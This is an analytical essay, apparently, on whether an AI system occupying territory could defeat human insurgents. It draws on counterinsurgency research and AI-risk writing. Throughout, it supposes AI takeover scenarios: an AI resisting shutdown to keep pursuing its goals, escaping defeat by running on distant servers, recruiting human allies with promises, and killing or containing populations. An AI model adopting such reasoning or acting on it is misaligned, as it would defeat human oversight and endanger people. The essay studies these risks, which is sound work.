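The identification problem could also shrink, because an AI system could read and compare far more reports than any police force. Davidson and colleagues expect loyal AI systems to make surveillance much easier for a government, and Zhukov found some evidence that governments with many secret police agencies could suppress resistance with less violence.

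However, much of the most useful information in past wars came from people who chose to give it. Iraqis called the 101st Airborne's phone line partly because they had met its soldiers on foot. No one knows whether people would inform on their neighbors as readily to a machine. Lyall, Blair and Imai found that Afghans reacted more strongly to harm from NATO forces than to harm from the Taliban. People might resent rule by a machine even more than rule by foreigners, or they might prefer it to rule by a hated neighboring country.

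An occupier that will never leave has an advantage in recruiting informers, because they have less reason to fear that it will abandon them. But if Edelstein is right that people tolerate occupation better when they expect it to end, its permanence might also create more insurgents.

How much an AI occupier would need people depends on its supply of working machines. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes the findings of a 2025 RAND report on AI and human extinction, of which he was the lead author. His team concluded that to wipe out humanity, an AI system would have to acquire that objective, gain control of the physical systems that could do the killing, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support.

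An AI occupier would need physical control, and either human help or the ability to do without it. As long as mines, power stations and factories need human workers, it would have to win or force their cooperation, much as a colonial government does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't expect this dependence to last. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare people to horses after the invention of the car. Most horses disappeared once machines could do their work, and the survivors were either still useful or belonged to people who loved them. The writer Gregory Stock takes the opposite view in Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, arguing that an AI system wouldn't need to get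 rid of people, because they are so useful.

Both could be right at different times. People are very useful to AI systems as long as nothing else can build chips and repair power lines, but they might not be once robots can do that work.

The timing of the resistance therefore matters. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) distinguishes a sudden loss of human control from a gradual one. In a sudden takeover, the AI system might still depend on human workers. In a gradual one, companies and governments would already have replaced most of them, perhaps without any violence. People who began to resist only then would have lost much of their economic leverage.

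Outside help for insurgents was one of the best predictors of defeat in Lyall's analysis. If an AI system held one country, other governments might help the insurgents there, since their people would presumably see the system as a threat. An AI system that controlled the whole world would leave insurgents with no outside government to help them and no safe territory across a border.

### Patience is not the same as progress

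In the staying rule, an AI occupier differs mainly in having a lower c, the yearly cost of fighting on, so it will stay even when h, its chance of winning, is small. But a lower c doesn't directly raise h, because using expendable machines doesn't make villagers more willing to talk.

Patience could still add up to victory if h stayed constant. An occupier that has a chance h of winning each year, and never leaves, will have won within n years with probability

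1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of winning | Won within 20 years | Won within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to humanity's survival, takes this reasoning much further in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It replies to Vermeer that an AI system already in control would be in no hurry, because it could expect to keep control for billions of years.

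That reply assumes that humanity has already lost control for good, while an occupier facing an insurgency is still trying to establish control. We also have no reason to expect h to stay constant for a century. It might rise as the AI system learns about the population or improves its machines, or fall if the insurgents adapt or each generation has new grievances. The table also leaves out the chance that the occupier loses. If each year the occupier has a 1 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of being destroyed by outsiders or a technical failure, its overall chance of winning is only about one half, however patient it is.

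The insurgents' prospects also change, because they can't hope for protests or an election in the occupier's home country, which mostly rules out winning by political attrition. Many might give up if they considered only their chance of victory, but their decision also depends on V, the difference in value between winning and submitting. V may be modest if people expect to live tolerably after submitting, but if they expect to die even if they submit, a tiny chance of winning is worth fighting for.

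Many insurgencies end in a compromise, and Goldstein explains why a compromise with an AI system might be hard to reach. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which fighting destroys resources, so both sides should prefer a deal that reflects their chances of winning. Suppose the two sides dispute something worth 100, each would lose resources worth 10 in a war, and both agree that the AI system has a 70 percent chance of winning. The AI system can expect 60 from fighting (70 minus 10) and the humans can expect 20 (30 minus 10). Any deal that gives the AI system between 60 and 80 is better for both than fighting.

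Suppose they disagree about the odds. The AI system puts its chance of winning at 90 percent, while the humans put theirs at 50 percent. The AI system will accept no less than 80 and the humans no less than 40, which adds up to 120, so no deal is possible. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a war of this kind would have no precedent.

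Even if the two sides agreed on the odds, they might not trust each other to keep a deal. If the AI system is getting stronger every year, people will expect it to demand more later, so they may prefer to fight while they still have a chance. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities or prisoners. Goldstein points out that an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, which makes such limits harder to agree on.

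These problems would be worst before a war or in its early years, because a long occupation would give both sides evidence about who was winning. But if the AI system kept improving, evidence from the first few years could soon be out of date, and so could any agreement based on it.

### An occupier with nowhere to go, or with no reason to stay

An AI system that people would shut down if it lost resembles Mack's settlers, who had no other home to withdraw to. Its V would be high because losing the war would end its ability to pursue any of its goals. That would give it a reason to resist being shut down even if it didn't fear death. Goldstein notes the more general argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, autonomy and resources.

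However, software doesn't have to be in the place it controls. An AI system that ran mainly on servers in another country could lose an occupied province and continue as before. It would be more like France in Indochina than like the white Rhodesians. If it wanted the province only for a mine that had since run out, it would have little reason to stay, and its ability to fight with few losses would matter less.

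An AI system is harder to compare with human settlers because it could lose everything in one country while its copies stayed safe in another. Its stake in any one territory would depend on how a defeat there affected the copies elsewhere. It might fight hard for an unimportant region if it expected a defeat there to encourage people elsewhere to shut it down. Soviet leaders had a similar fear about Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

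High stakes didn't save white rule in Rhodesia or the government of South Vietnam. An AI system fighting for its existence would be hard to wear down, but people could still beat it if they could destroy what it ran on. Karnofsky accepts that the possibility of people switching off servers would make things harder for AI systems, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way around it.

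Kertzer found that leaders' traits affect resolve. An AI system's equivalent of those traits would be the tendencies it acquired in training. Two systems with the same stakes might therefore differ greatly in how long they kept fighting, and either might fight for more or less time than the expected gains and losses justified.

### When the occupier doesn't need people to obey

Karnofsky defines the defeat of humanity as an outcome in which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. An occupier would need a different amount of compliance for each of these aims. Enslaving people requires their compliance every day because they have to work, containing them requires less, and killing them requires none.

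Strong states in Sullivan's data often failed when they needed the other side to cooperate. An AI system would need such cooperation if it wanted people to run its factories, but not if it wanted only the land.

The record of occupations is weak evidence about wars in which the stronger side wants the population gone. Most of the occupiers that lost after 1945 wanted to govern people, or to help a local government do so. Wars to remove a population are also the most likely to be missing from Lyall and Wilson's list, because few records of them survive.

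Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system that has no use for people. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely result of rushing to build superhuman AI is that the AI uses up the Earth for its own purposes and humanity dies in the process. They add that the title of their book isn't a claim of complete certainty. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they argue that an AI system would preserve humanity only if people were the best means to something it preferred, which they think is unlikely for almost any preference.

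In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses a historical example to answer economists who might object that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but they often valued the land more than anything its inhabitants could offer in trade. The example is sound, though it shows only that trade doesn't guarantee safety. Colonizers also often kept local people alive for their labor.

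An AI system might also place a small value on human lives for their own sake. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has made this argument, and a commenter on *ASIs Will Not Leave Just a Little Sunlight for Earth* complains that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't answer it. If Christiano is right, a very powerful system might leave people alone on part of the Earth because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. It would then have little need to occupy the places where they lived.

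Vermeer's team initially hypothesized that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. After examining nuclear war, disease and climate change, they concluded that AI-caused extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

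These obstacles would protect humanity from extinction much better than from defeat. If a few thousand people survived in remote places, humanity would not be extinct, but an AI system could still hold every city and power station. An AI system that was unable to kill everyone might also be able to kill or drive out enough people to end an insurgency in one region. Vermeer's report is about extinction, which is a narrower question than whether an AI occupier would win.

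The history of occupation is more relevant where the population stays and the AI system needs people to work, pay or at least not help the insurgents. It can threaten them, but it has to know whom to threaten, and they have to believe that obeying will keep them safe.

### Could an AI occupier have an audience after all?

Someone may be able to hold the AI system to account after all, for instance if it has human backers. A president or company director who commands an army of loyal, tireless machines has no soldiers to persuade, but he can still get bored, run short of money, or die and leave the war to someone who doesn't want it. Kertzer's finding about leaders' traits would then matter more, because a single person would be making the decision.

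An AI system acting for itself might also rely on people. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit human allies, for instance by promising to treat them better after a victory. If these allies ran the occupier's power stations or guarded its buildings, they could change their minds and turn against it, much as an army can mutiny.

Other AI systems could threaten an AI occupier, as a rival government or a dissatisfied general could threaten a human one. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* imagines an American and a Chinese system that take control of their countries' defenses in 2030 and destroy each other within hours, along with nearly all advanced technology. The scenario illustrates a danger an AI occupier might face besides the people it rules, but it is fiction and so is not evidence that rival systems would fight.

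Whether the existence of rival AI systems would help the insurgents depends on how those systems treat each other. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among them would be little comfort if they shared an interest in overcoming humanity and were willing to coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AI systems might respect each other's property without respecting people's, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. By this reasoning, a rival system wouldn't punish an AI occupier for cruelty to people. It might still arm the insurgents to weaken the occupier, as the United States did in Afghanistan in the 1980s.

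Copies of the same system could disagree as well. For convenience, Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this possibility by definition, counting copies that work towards the same end as pieces of one AI. They think it is hard to predict whether one system or several would dominate. They also suggest that AI systems might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or build a successor that represented all their goals.

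Goldstein is less sure that AI systems would act together. He describes how they might develop their own government, with taxes and police, but also considers that individual systems might be poorly coordinated. In that case, he thinks they might fight human governments as guerrillas, which would make the AI systems the insurgents rather than the occupier.

If the copies could read each other's intentions, rebellion might become much harder or much easier. Human plotters in Weeks's account stay quiet because they can't be sure who will join them. Copies that wanted to end an occupation could know at once how many others agreed. If they were a small minority, the rest could find them and switch them off. But if most agreed, they could change the policy in a day, so an AI occupier might show no sign of weakening before it left.

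### Why results from human governments don't carry over

Lyall's finding that having voters makes no difference to who wins does not show that an AI occupier, which has no audience at all, would lose about as often as France or the Soviet Union. He compared human governments with each other, and all of them had officers who could plot and soldiers who could run away. An AI occupier has neither, so it is far outside the range of cases his result covers.

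Suppose we scored every occupier's audience from 0 (none) to 100, with Stalin's government at 10, Gorbachev's at 40 and France's at 90, and found that occupiers lost 40 percent of their wars at every score from 10 to 100. The rate at 0 might also be 40 percent, or it might drop to 5 percent because an army that can't mutiny is different in kind from one that rarely does. Data from human wars would fit both possibilities equally well. Lyall's actual estimates are much less precise than this example, especially for occupiers.

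The claim that an AI occupier would win because it has no audience has the same problem. Stalin's campaign in western Ukraine is the closest precedent, but it was only one war, and his government had millions of people to staff its police, army and local administration.

An AI system would not necessarily suffer the usual handicap of occupiers, which may come from nationalist resistance, ignorance of the population or the option of going home. An AI occupier might still face nationalist resistance, but be less ignorant of the population and lack the option of going home. Nobody knows how much each factor contributes for human occupiers, so we can't estimate how large an AI system's handicap would be.

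More data on human wars would make Lyall's estimates more precise but would not add any cases with an AI occupier. Researchers could still study some of the causes separately. They could test, for example, whether people give information to a machine as readily as to a soldier, or whether copies of one AI system keep the same goals after months of different work.
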